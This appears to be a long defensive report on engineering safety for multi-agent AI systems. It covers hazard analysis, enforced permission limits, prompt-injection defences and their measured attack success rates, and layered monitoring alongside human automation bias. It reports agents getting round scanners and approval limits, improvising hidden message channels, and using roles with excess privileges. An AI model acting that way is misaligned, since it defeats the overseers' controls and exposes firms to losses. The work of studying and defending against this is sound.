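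In their reply to Perrow, Dulac and colleagues agree that his warning about redundancy is convincing, but point out that redundancy is only one way to improve safety, and among the least effective and most expensive. Designers can also remove a hazardous material, simplify the system, loosen the connections between parts, or make unsafe actions physically impossible. These measures can prevent whole classes of accident without a list of every cause. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which help passengers whatever made the ship sink.

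Dulac and colleagues accept that people usually cannot predict every accident in a complex system, and Perrow would agree that looser coupling makes a system safer. They disagree mainly about whether designers can loosen the coupling enough and still have a useful system. That question is especially difficult for a firm that bought 100 agents for their ability to share what they know.

### Starting from the loss

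Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, to find hazards that do not begin with a broken part. In her view, accidents happen when a system's controls fail to keep its behaviour within safe limits. *RL-STPA* (2026) divides the method into five steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, work out why those actions might occur, and derive safety requirements.

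For the invoice firm, one loss is paying someone it does not owe. A hazard that could lead to this loss is a payment order in the bank's queue with an account number the supplier has not confirmed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI, derives the basic constraints by inverting the hazards. Inverting this hazard gives the rule that no order in the queue may carry an unconfirmed account number.

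The control structure shows who can change what, and what they learn in return:

| Controller | What it controls | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Payment rules, and confirmation of new account numbers | Bank statements, suppliers' complaints and the agents' reports |
| Payment agents | Payment orders, and holds on a supplier's payments | The shared store, invoices and the payment log |
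| Bank | The movement of money | Payment orders and the firm's instructions |

A control action can be unsafe in four standard ways. The controller may fail to take it, take it when it is unsafe, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The analysts apply these possibilities to each control action. For the payment agents, they might find the following:

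| Kind of unsafe action | Example | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken | A supplier's account number changes, and no agent places a hold on its payments | Every change of account number must trigger a hold automatically |
| Taken when unsafe | An agent releases a payment to an unconfirmed account | Payments may go only to accounts on the confirmed list |
| Wrong time or order | An agent places a hold after the day's orders have left for the bank | The firm must check for holds at the moment it sends each order |
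| Stopped too soon or continued too long | An agent lifts a hold because other agents agree with the new number | Only the finance manager may lift a hold, after confirming the number with the supplier |

The analysts next ask why each unsafe action might occur. In Leveson's method, they pay particular attention to what a controller believes about the system. An agent might lift a hold because it has found three notes with the same account number, unaware that all three came from one misread letter. The firm would then need a rule that agents' notes never count as confirmation.

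The finance manager can hold false beliefs too. If a forged letter includes a telephone number, the manager might call it and unknowingly speak to the thief. This scenario adds another constraint, that the manager must call the number the firm had on file before the letter arrived.

These rules would have stopped the payments after the misread letter, although none of them mentions misread letters. Most of them would also work against a forged email or a false note from an unknown source. However, the rules still have to be enforced, and an agent that can edit the confirmed list may remove the protection.

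The best evidence for STPA that Leveson describes comes from a fertiliser plant. A qualified HAZOP team studied part of the plant before it opened and recommended 436 actions, but did not notice that an automatic cutoff was missing. The missing cutoff later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team then analysed the same design without knowing about the fire. It used less than half as many people and less than half the time, and identified both the problem and a correction that would have prevented it.

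This result is impressive, but it comes from one plant, which had already had an accident that the HAZOP missed. Such a comparison could show that STPA does better on that kind of accident, but it gives little idea how often a HAZOP would find something that STPA missed. Leveson also developed STPA, and she acknowledges that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

### What STPA can still miss

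STPA's four kinds of unsafe action apply only to the actions in the analysts' diagram, so the method can look more complete than it is. Taylor and colleagues ran into the same problem in 1982. Their methods covered every disturbance within a model of the plant but missed hazards because the model was incomplete. For example, they had overlooked that pipes can also store liquid.

OpenAI's package service, which agents turned into a message board, is a close parallel. An analyst whose diagram showed the service only as a source of software would have had no reason to examine messages between agents. The analyst would not have found that connection by checking the four kinds of unsafe action more carefully.

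Simplifying a diagram can also hide failures. The invoice firm's analysts would probably draw one box for all 25 payment agents, since separate boxes would be tedious to draw and hard to read. But a single box doesn't show messages between the agents, so the analysts could miss that several of them might persuade one another to lift a hold.

STPA also depends on the list of losses. If the invoice firm considers only lost money, it may never examine whether its agents could reveal suppliers' private information. A list of losses is usually much shorter than a list of causes. The firm can ask suppliers, staff and customers which losses they would find unacceptable, but the list can still be incomplete.

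Learned behaviour is also harder to analyse. *RL-STPA* notes that the steps of STPA correspond clearly to engineered parts in a traditional system, but need reinterpretation when a controller is a trained neural network. Engineers can read the rule that makes an ordinary controller open a valve, but they usually have to infer the possible reasons for an agent's decision to lift a hold from its inputs and behaviour. Allowing only the manager to lift a hold is useful partly because it does not require engineers to infer those reasons correctly.

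Firms may also use language models to carry out the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such a tool and identifies hazards in it. Someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of the system, or the tool could email a report before anyone had resolved its validation errors. If the invoice firm used the same model to process letters and to search for hazards in that work, the search might miss the same problems that the processing missed.

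### Preparing for the loss of a function

A different approach is to decide which functions the system must keep performing, and prepare to restore those functions after any failure. The US nuclear industry adopted a version of this after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside electricity. The plant had plenty of backup generators, but a tsunami then flooded most of them, and three reactors melted down.

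In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare for a simultaneous loss of all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water. The industry's response, called FLEX, focuses on cooling the reactor core and used fuel and protecting the containment building. Staff first rely on installed equipment, such as batteries. They then connect portable pumps and generators from elsewhere on the site, and later receive more equipment from national centres in Memphis and Phoenix.

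Under FLEX, the staff can connect a portable pump without knowing whether a flood, a storm or an unfamiliar electrical fault disabled the original one. Planners still have to think about hazards, because they must choose which earthquakes and floods the pump's storage building must survive. The staff also need enough time to connect the pump, and the reactor must still be intact enough for water to help.

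FLEX would have been less useful at Three Mile Island, because another pump would not have corrected the operators' misunderstanding of the reactor's state. That misunderstanding led them to reduce the flow of emergency water they already had.

The invoice firm could apply the same idea to its own vital functions, which are knowing what it owes, paying its most important suppliers and controlling its bank account. It could keep original invoices and confirmed account numbers where agents cannot change them, and train a few people to pay 20 urgent invoices a day by hand. It should also arrange with the bank for a person to be able to cut off the agents' access. These preparations would work after many failures, including some that nobody had listed.

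Restoring a backup may not fix an agent failure. Suppose a false note entered the store in March and the firm discovered it in June. A backup from May would contain the note and any summaries based on it, so restoring that backup could restart the problem. The firm would need original documents to rebuild its records, as well as recent backups.

The greater difference is that agents can respond to a repair. Floodwater does not behave differently because staff have moved a generator uphill, but OpenAI's agents built a new message board after the company repaired the package service. The invoice firm's staff would therefore need to cut off the agents' access before restoring payments, and keep it off while they worked out what the agents could still reach.

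Adaptation also affects the failure rates in a fault tree. Engineers can often estimate how frequently a valve sticks, because adding an alarm does not change how the valve behaves. But an agent might change its behavior in response to a new safeguard, like the one in Reid and colleagues' example that split its orders to avoid an approval limit. A failure rate measured before the limit was introduced would have been useless afterwards.

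For this reason, methods based on frequencies transfer poorly to adaptive agents, but a constraint can remain useful when the agents' behaviour changes. For example, the payment gate would block payments to an unconfirmed account however often the agents asked, as long as they could not change its software or its list.

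## How do bounded permissions limit harm nobody predicted?

Bounded permissions are enforced limits on what agents can reach, spend or change, whatever the agents decide to do. For example, a daily limit on payments caps the invoice firm's losses from bad payments, even if nobody predicted their cause, because every payment must go through the payment gate.

The designers still have to predict which losses matter and identify every route by which money can leave. If the agents can also issue refunds or use a company credit card, a cap on bank transfers won't limit those losses. But there are far fewer routes than possible causes of a loss, and designers create most of the routes themselves when they give agents access. They can still miss one, as OpenAI's designers did with the package service before the Hugging Face incident.

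### Least privilege and complete mediation

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) observed that nobody had a complete method for building large general-purpose systems without flaws. They therefore offered eight design principles drawn from experience, several of which apply directly to agents.

The best-known principle for limiting permissions is least privilege, which says that every program and user should have only the access needed for the job. An agent that reads letters needs to see scans and write notes, but it doesn't need to make payments. Another principle is to refuse access unless somebody has granted it. If a firm allows payments only to confirmed suppliers' accounts, it also blocks payments to thieves it has never heard of, which a list of known fraudsters' accounts would miss.

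Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000 a few days into the negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A check at the moment of purchase would have prevented this.

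The check also has to be outside the agent, because an agent can be manipulated into breaking a rule. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with carefully written hidden instructions, using 500 attacks per model in each of two agent designs. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time in one design and 79.05% in the other.

*AgentCap* (2026) puts a check between an agent and its tools that passes on a request only if the agent has authority for it. A deceived agent can still request a forbidden action, but the check stops the request before it reaches the tool. Reminding an agent of its task, by contrast, helps only sometimes. In tests reported in *ToolFence* (2026), repeating the user's request cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to 9.6% on one benchmark, but only from 76.3% to 72.1% on another that used attacks spread over long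 tasks.

### One agent's limit and the fleet's limit

Suppose the firm gives each of its 100 agents a daily payment limit of $1,000. Together the agents can lose $100,000 a day, and could easily do so if they all relied on the same false note. Least privilege reduces the maximum loss to $25,000 by allowing only the 25 agents that need to make payments to do so. A fleet-wide cap of $10,000 a day limits the loss to that amount, however the agents interact.

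A fleet-wide cap also limits spending when agents adapt in some ways to get around narrower limits. Agents can avoid a limit on single orders by splitting a large order into smaller ones, but the cap applies to the total. If agents can launch other agents, each with its own $1,000 limit, the individual limits set no maximum on total spending. Reid and colleagues recommend that a new agent receive only part of its parent's authority, and that the platform limit how many agents can run at once.

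The cap works only if one program counts every payment as it goes out. If agents checked the day's total for themselves, ten of them could each see that $1,000 remained and all spend it.

With only a shared cap, one faulty agent could use up the whole $10,000 by nine in the morning and leave nothing for genuine invoices. The firm should therefore keep the individual limits as well, so that at least ten agents would have to go wrong to exhaust the cap.

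Several other limits depend on similarly little knowledge of causes:

- **Separate identities.** If agents share an account, the gate can't apply individual limits, and the firm can't cut off one agent without cutting off the rest. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy its own identity, even when the copies are identical, and never letting an agent borrow a person's login.
- **Short-lived credentials.** A pass that expires after 15 minutes limits how long a thief or a forgotten agent can use it, even if nobody has noticed a problem. Agents that run for months need constant renewals, so the firm must check each time that the agent should still have access.
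- **Network limits.** The firm can let agents connect only to named services, and treat a web address in a supplier's email as text instead of somewhere to go.
- **Reversible actions.** If the bank holds each payment for a day, the firm can cancel it. A delay can't help with private information, because nobody can make a recipient forget it.

### Safe permissions that combine badly

Suppose 10 of the firm's agents can read suppliers' confidential bank details but can't send email, and another 20 can send email but can't read the bank details. Anyone reviewing the agents one at a time would probably approve all 30.

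However, they all use the shared store. If one of the ten agents writes an account number in a note, any of the 20 can read the note and email the number to a stranger. There are 200 such pairs, and the firm can't find any of them by checking each agent's permissions separately. It has to check what information can leave the firm by any path, as well as what each agent can do.

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) examined the difficulty of running a program without letting it pass on information. A program can leak information through shared files, but also through things nobody intended for communication, such as how busy it makes the computer. Closing every such channel is very hard, but the firm can still greatly reduce leaks by closing those that can carry the most information. An agent could put an entire supplier database in a shared note but would struggle to transmit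 it by varying the computer's workload.

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is to minimise the mechanisms that many users share and depend on. A store that all 100 agents read and write is such a mechanism. The firm could keep bank details in a separate store, but it would lose some of the shared knowledge it bought the agents for.

Reid and colleagues also describe a less burdensome option, which is to give agents placeholders instead of confidential data. An agent would write "account of supplier 212", and ordinary software would insert the real account number only after checking that the recipient was allowed to see it. Agents can't leak a number they never received, but they could still leak any confidential data the firm forgot to replace.

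Permissions can also combine through requests. In the confused deputy problem, an agent that lacks a permission asks another agent that has it, and the second agent carries out the request as if it were legitimate. For example, an agent that reads letters can't lift a hold on a supplier's payments, but it might ask a payment agent to do so. The payment agent has permission to lift holds, so checking only its identity wouldn't catch the problem.

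Reid and colleagues note that this problem is older than AI. They say language models are especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. They recommend narrowing the authority at each handover and checking it again before every privileged action. The payment agent could then lift the hold only if the finance manager had approved it, however many agents had passed on the request.

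### CaMeL and the gap between agents

CaMeL, a design from 2025, protects a single agent that has to read text from strangers. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that it divides the work between two language models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps. The second reads untrusted material, such as a supplier's letter, but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check each action against a policy.

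For an invoice, the program might read the amount, look up the supplier's confirmed account and prepare a payment. If the invoice contained a hidden instruction to email the supplier list to a stranger, the program would not send it, because it has no step that sends email. The amount on the invoice could still be false, so the firm would also need a policy on amounts.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this protection doesn't carry over to a group. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One retrieved records from a database, another summarised them, and a third sent the summary. The first two treated the records as untrusted. But the third received the summary inside its instructions, so it treated a command hidden in the records as part of its job. This was an interaction failure, since each agent had followed its own rules.

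They also prove that the problem is general for agents arranged in a hierarchy, under fairly mild assumptions about what users can ask for. Suppose an agent reads untrusted data. If there is an agent below it, it can pass the data down inside an instruction. If there is one above it, it can pass the data up, and the higher agent can send it back down inside a later instruction. So in any such system of two or more agents, some request will let untrusted data change what an agent plans to do. (Many ordinary requests may still be safe.)

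Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into trusted instructions and untrusted data, and hides the data from the model that plans the receiving agent's steps. Untrusted data can still affect which of the planned steps an agent takes, but it can't add new ones. The invoice firm's shared store isn't a hierarchy, so the proof doesn't apply directly, but it seems sensible to take the same precaution there and never let agents treat a note in the store as an instruction.

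### What enforcement costs

Researchers have tested several other ways to enforce permissions:

- *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) works out from the user's request which tools a task should need, and flags any use of others.
- *PACE* (2026) blocks actions beyond the agent's authority before they reach a tool.
- *Bounded Agents* (2026) enforces limits on what agents can do when they delegate work.

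Most of the results below come from AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks with hundreds of attacked versions, or from a multi-agent adaptation of it. The results on CaMeL's drawbacks come from a separate set of 112 professional tasks.

| Method | Attacks that still succeeded | Cost to ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2%, down from 12.9% | 21.6 points of task success |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0%, down from 12.9% | About 24.8 points of task success |
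| *PACE* | 0 of 30, down from 21 of 30 | At most 2.92 points of task success |
| *Least-Privilege Auditing* | About 93% fewer than before | At least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan left out |
| *Bounded Agents* | 18 of 609 | 8.6 points of task success in interactive use |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests used different models and attacks. The samples also vary in size. *PACE* was tested with only 30 attempts, so the true success rate against it could be as high as 11%.

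The *Bounded Agents* result is the most relevant to unpredicted failures. The researchers inserted the harmful action directly, as if an attacker had complete control of the agent, instead of trying to trick the model. The limits therefore had to work whatever the reason for the action, and they stopped about 97% of the attempts. However, the harmful actions came from a fixed benchmark, so the result doesn't show how the limits would handle a kind of harm nobody thought to include.

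CaMeL's average results combine very different results for individual models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of 949 attempts against GPT-4.1 and in none of 949 against GPT-5.5, so it brought no measurable benefit for GPT-5.5 on this test. Similarly, in a small live trial for *Least-Privilege Auditing*, an agent without any defence ignored the hidden instructions in all 20 runs.

It seems premature to conclude that better models will make enforced limits unnecessary. The benchmark attacks don't adjust to the model they face, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite larger tests in which adaptive attacks had some success against every leading model tested. Hidden instructions are also only one cause of harm. The invoice firm has most reason to worry about an honest mistake that spreads through a shared store, and none of these figures measures how well permissions contain that.

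The loss in task success may shrink as models improve. For the two strongest models tested, using CaMeL on each agent lowered task success by 13.4 points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by less than one further point. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without any policies on data, and adding policies would probably block more legitimate work.

Whether the limits are worth their cost depends on how much the agents could lose without them. Suppose the invoice firm handles 200 invoices a day and its limits leave 15% of them for a person, at $10 each. That costs $300 a day, or $75,000 over 250 working days. The limits would be worthwhile if they prevented one $100,000 loss a year, but not if they prevented only one $10,000 loss.

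Restrictions can also make agents less useful in ways that task success doesn't measure. Reid and colleagues report that organisations often restrict agents until they fit a traditional risk assessment, which leaves mostly narrow, procedural tasks. A firm that wanted its agents to solve unfamiliar problems may end up with agents that do mostly routine work.

### Agents from other organisations

So far the firm has controlled every agent. The study by Reid and colleagues examines what happens when it doesn't, distinguishing systems run by one organisation, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents* describes the study as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute.

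| Control | One organisation | Several organisations with common rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing permissions or switching agents off | Covers every agent | Covers only the organisation's own agents, unless the rules go further | Covers only the organisation's own agents |
| Tracing what happened | One organisation can keep a full record | Each organisation has part of the record, and needs shared systems to join the parts | Many agents may have no identity that anyone can verify |
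| Reversing an action | The organisation can often do it alone | Needs the other side's cooperation or a dispute process | There may be nobody to appeal to |
| Testing the whole system | Possible, though difficult | Needs joint tests | The organisation can only simulate agents it may meet |

A firm can lose these controls without noticing, even if it changes nothing itself. If a supplier starts using an agent to answer the invoice firm's emails, the firm's system now includes an agent that the firm can't inspect or switch off.

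The $10,000 cap still works, because it applies to money leaving the firm's own account. Limits that depend on knowing who the other party is are weaker. Suppose the firm allows payments of up to $500 to any new trading partner. One person posing as 100 partners could then collect $50,000. This is a realistic concern, since Reid and colleagues report that security researchers linked the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to about 17,000 human owners. An overall cap on payments to new partners would avoid the problem.

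Mistakes also become harder to reverse. In the server example, the seller may have shipped the equipment before the buyer discovers the error, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A waiting period before deals become final would help, but the buyer can't impose one alone.

Some limits put a careful firm at a disadvantage. If many companies' agents draw on a scarce shared resource, a firm that restricts its own agents leaves more for the others. Reid and colleagues conclude that whoever runs the shared environment has to enforce such limits on everyone.

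### Limits that weaken, and harm they allow

Limits also tend to loosen over time. People complain the same day when a limit blocks a payment, but nobody notices the losses it prevents, so nearly all the pressure is to loosen the limit. If the firm adds one permission a week, each for a sensible reason, and never removes any, its agents will have 52 more after a year. The space shuttle's 3,000 waivers probably built up in a similar way.

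Nobody seems to have measured how quickly this happens with agents. But when at least 15% of harmless tasks need a tool outside the plan, as in *Least-Privilege Auditing*, staff will often have reason to ask for exceptions. Sending each request to a person for approval shifts the pressure to that person. Making every exception expire after a week would probably work better, because staff would have to act to keep it. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted protection to be easy enough to use that people would routinely apply it correctly.

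People can also set limits wrongly. The buyer in the server example typed $20,000 instead of $10,000, and Anthropic's security evaluations mistakenly left models connected to the internet. But a simple limit is much easier to test than an agent. The firm can submit payments totalling $10,001 and see whether the gate refuses the last one. Reid and colleagues also suggest that testers take the model's place and try to get past the restrictions themselves. These tests cover only the routes somebody thinks to try, so they could still miss a forgotten company credit card.

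Even a perfectly enforced limit allows any harm that fits within it. For example, a payment gate can let through a forged invoice from a genuine supplier. A spending cap doesn't prevent an agent from sending a supplier an insulting email, and no limit on what agents may do can make them pay an urgent invoice they have ignored.

Losses under the daily cap can still add up if nobody notices them. If a false note led the agents to misspend the full $10,000 every day and went unnoticed from March until June, about 90 days, the firm would lose $900,000 without exceeding its limit. A monthly cap of $50,000 would reduce that to about $150,000, though the firm's genuine payments would have to fit under it too.

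## How should monitoring be layered, and what can people add?

A spending limit caps a loss but doesn't alert anyone to it. If the invoice firm's agents misspend money without exceeding the daily cap, monitoring should reveal the loss within days instead of months.

Layered monitoring means using several different checks on behaviour, so that one may catch what another misses. A check can cover a single action, a whole run by one agent, or the whole population of agents. It can look for known problems or for departures from normal behaviour.

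### Actions, runs and populations

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, has an "auto mode" in which a language model checks potentially risky actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked for read-only access to billing information and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The check caught the mismatch because it compares each action with what the user asked for, so nobody had to list this mistake beforehand.

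Checks on single actions can miss harm that comes from a sequence of actions. OpenAI's long-running model once tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a scanner blocked its first attempt, the model kept trying through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops. If the model seems about to bypass a restriction, the monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who can let it continue if the alarm was false.

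Even a careful reading of every run could miss a failure spread thinly across many agents. It is ordinary for an invoice agent to record a supplier's new bank account, but if 30 agents record the same new account within an hour and only one of them has read a letter from the supplier, a claim is spreading through the shared store. In late May, people at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board, but counting the separate runs that wrote to the package service would probably have given them a better idea of the scale.

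A monitor that follows one agent can also lose context when work passes to another agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when a main agent delegates a task to a helper, the helper's monitor treats the instruction as if it came from the user, so almost any task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it, and reviews the helper's actions before the results go back to the main agent.

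At each level, the firm can look for patterns it already knows or for anything unusual:

| Level | Known pattern | Departure from normal | Unforeseen failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | A payment to an unconfirmed account | An agent that has never sent email starts to send it | A familiar harm with an unfamiliar cause |
| Whole run | Repeated attempts after a refusal | A five-minute job is still running after an hour | A harmful sequence of harmless steps |
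| Population | One new account number in many agents' notes | Agents that normally work separately start exchanging files | Cooperation or a shared error that nobody expected |

Checks for known patterns give clear alerts, but they only help with an unforeseen failure if it produces a pattern somebody listed for another reason. Checks for departures from normal don't depend on a listed pattern, but most unusual events are harmless, such as a rush of invoices in December. These checks also need a stable idea of what is normal, and the firm loses that whenever it replaces the model, which is when new failures are most likely. If a false note was already in the store when the firm measured "normal", it would be part of the baseline.

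Agents can also hide a fault by compensating for it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) warned that automatic controls in factories can hide a trend this way until it is beyond control. In the invoice firm, one agent might pay bills twice while another recovers the money. The daily totals would look normal, so the firm should also monitor how much correcting its agents do.

A more reliable kind of check tests for a relationship that should appear in any correct result, so people don't have to predict what will go wrong. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes an example from their fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory. An agent had to label when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs and checked that they alternated. If they didn't, something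 earlier in the analysis was already wrong.

In another task at the same laboratory, the agent had to average the speeds of a group of flies. It used the speed of just one fly, and by chance the answer was close enough to pass. The researchers found the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. The invoice firm can do the same kind of review by checking that every payment traces back to an order and a delivery, in addition to checking that the amount looks right.

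### When the layers share a weakness

Suppose the firm checks each action, monitors whole runs and checks the population, and each of these layers misses 10% of harmful cases. If the layers miss cases independently, all three will miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of harmful cases.

Now suppose that all three layers miss 5% of harmful cases for a shared reason, such as looking up the correct bank account in the same corrupted store. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the remaining cases, and all three miss the same one by coincidence only about 0.01% of the time. Together they miss just over 5%, about 50 times the rate in the first calculation. A fourth layer that used the same store would make almost no difference, while fixing half of the shared cases would roughly halve the total.

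Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. (Leveson also developed STPA.) Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran every version on a million test cases.

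Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two tests on which eight programs failed. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers assumed that they could compare angles by comparing the cosines, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounded the numbers.

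Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one small problem, and said that several versions might still be more reliable than one, though not by as much as the theory predicts. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the pair accused some of them of inaccuracy. The experiment still shows that people working separately can make the same mistakes.

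Language models seem to share even more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

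Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If *k* models have errors with an average correlation of *r*, their votes carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli tested nine models from seven model families and found an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. This 5.1% rate is close to the shared weakness in the invented example.

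The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But Kohli estimates that differences in difficulty explain only a small part of the shortfall, and even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

Monitors from different companies may still make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right over 90% of the time on one set of examples, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Errors were about as similar between models from different companies as between three of Google's Gemini models.

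Better models may not help either. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between people.

Weaker models add some independence. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the group's effective number of independent votes doubled from about 1.9 to 3.8, and its majority vote's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% without the small models, so diversity didn't fully make up for the weaker judges. On a second set of examples, about safety, the mixed group did best.

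Instead of taking a vote, the firm can investigate whenever any monitor objects. In the Colombian law study, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. By investigating every objection, the firm can benefit when only one monitor is right, but it will also have to investigate more false alarms.

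Giving the monitors different evidence probably helps more. A rule can compare an account number with the confirmed list, a model can read the run, and a person can telephone the supplier. These checks have fewer ways to fail together than three models reading the same notes. Anthropic does something similar in auto mode by withholding the agent's own explanations from the model that checks its actions, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A separate monitor that reads the agent's reasoning would catch different cases, such as when the actions look harmless but the reasoning reveals a harmful aim.

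### A thousand alerts to find ten

Suppose the invoice firm's agents take 100,000 actions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor detects 99% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Each day, it will flag an average of 9.9 harmful actions and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones.

The firm therefore gets about 1,010 alerts a day, of which about 10 are real. Reviewing them at three minutes each takes about 50 hours, a full day's work for more than six people. A reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 99% of the time.

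Better detection would do nothing about the workload. The false alarm rate matters far more, as the table shows. The last two rows apply error rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode's two stages, a fast filter and a slower check of whatever the filter flags:

| Monitor | Harmful actions flagged, of 10 | False alarms a day | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 9.9 | 1,000 | 50 |
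| 99.9% detection, 1% false alarms | 10.0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 99% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 9.9 | 100 | 5.5 |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | 9.3 | 8,500 | 425 |
| Anthropic's filter and slower check | 8.3 | 400 | 20 |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but one more harmful action gets through each day. The invoice firm could not expect exactly these rates, since Anthropic measured false alarms on its own employees' coding and misses on only 52 dangerous actions. With a sample that small, the true miss rate of the full system could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

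Anthropic also avoids sending most alerts to people. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. A person gets involved after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. A false alarm therefore does little harm, because the agent usually only has to try again. But an agent may treat a block as an obstacle to get around, so the number of repeated blocks matters as much as the individual ones.

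The firm could also group its alerts. If a false bank account sets off 60 of them, a reviewer needs to see one case with 60 payments attached. The case takes little longer to review than a single payment, and its size shows that it is urgent.

### What people catch

People who supervise automated systems tend to accept the systems' suggestions too readily, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) calls automation bias. The problem is much older than modern AI and is well documented in aviation. Its likely causes include tiredness, heavy workloads, poor training and the way a system presents information.

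Anthropic at first reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. It also found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about running commands.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If only 10 in 100,000 requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of all requests. To find out whether reviewers notice harmful requests, someone has to plant some among the real ones.

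In an Anthropic study with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request partway through each coding session with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The two checks also did little to complement each other. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and people caught only six of those, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that were hard for the AI to catch seem to have been hard for people too.

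Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted to make auto mode the default, and its testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects. Its data from real use also favor auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with human approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users who chose different modes may have been doing different work.

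Bainbridge explained much of this four decades ago in writing about automated factories and aircraft. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Requiring them to write down the readings doesn't fix this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. She also pointed out that a firm automates decisions because a computer makes them faster and better, then gives a person the "impossible task" of checking them in real time.

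Approving agents' requests is a different kind of monotony, since something happens every few seconds, but the effect on attention appears to be similar.

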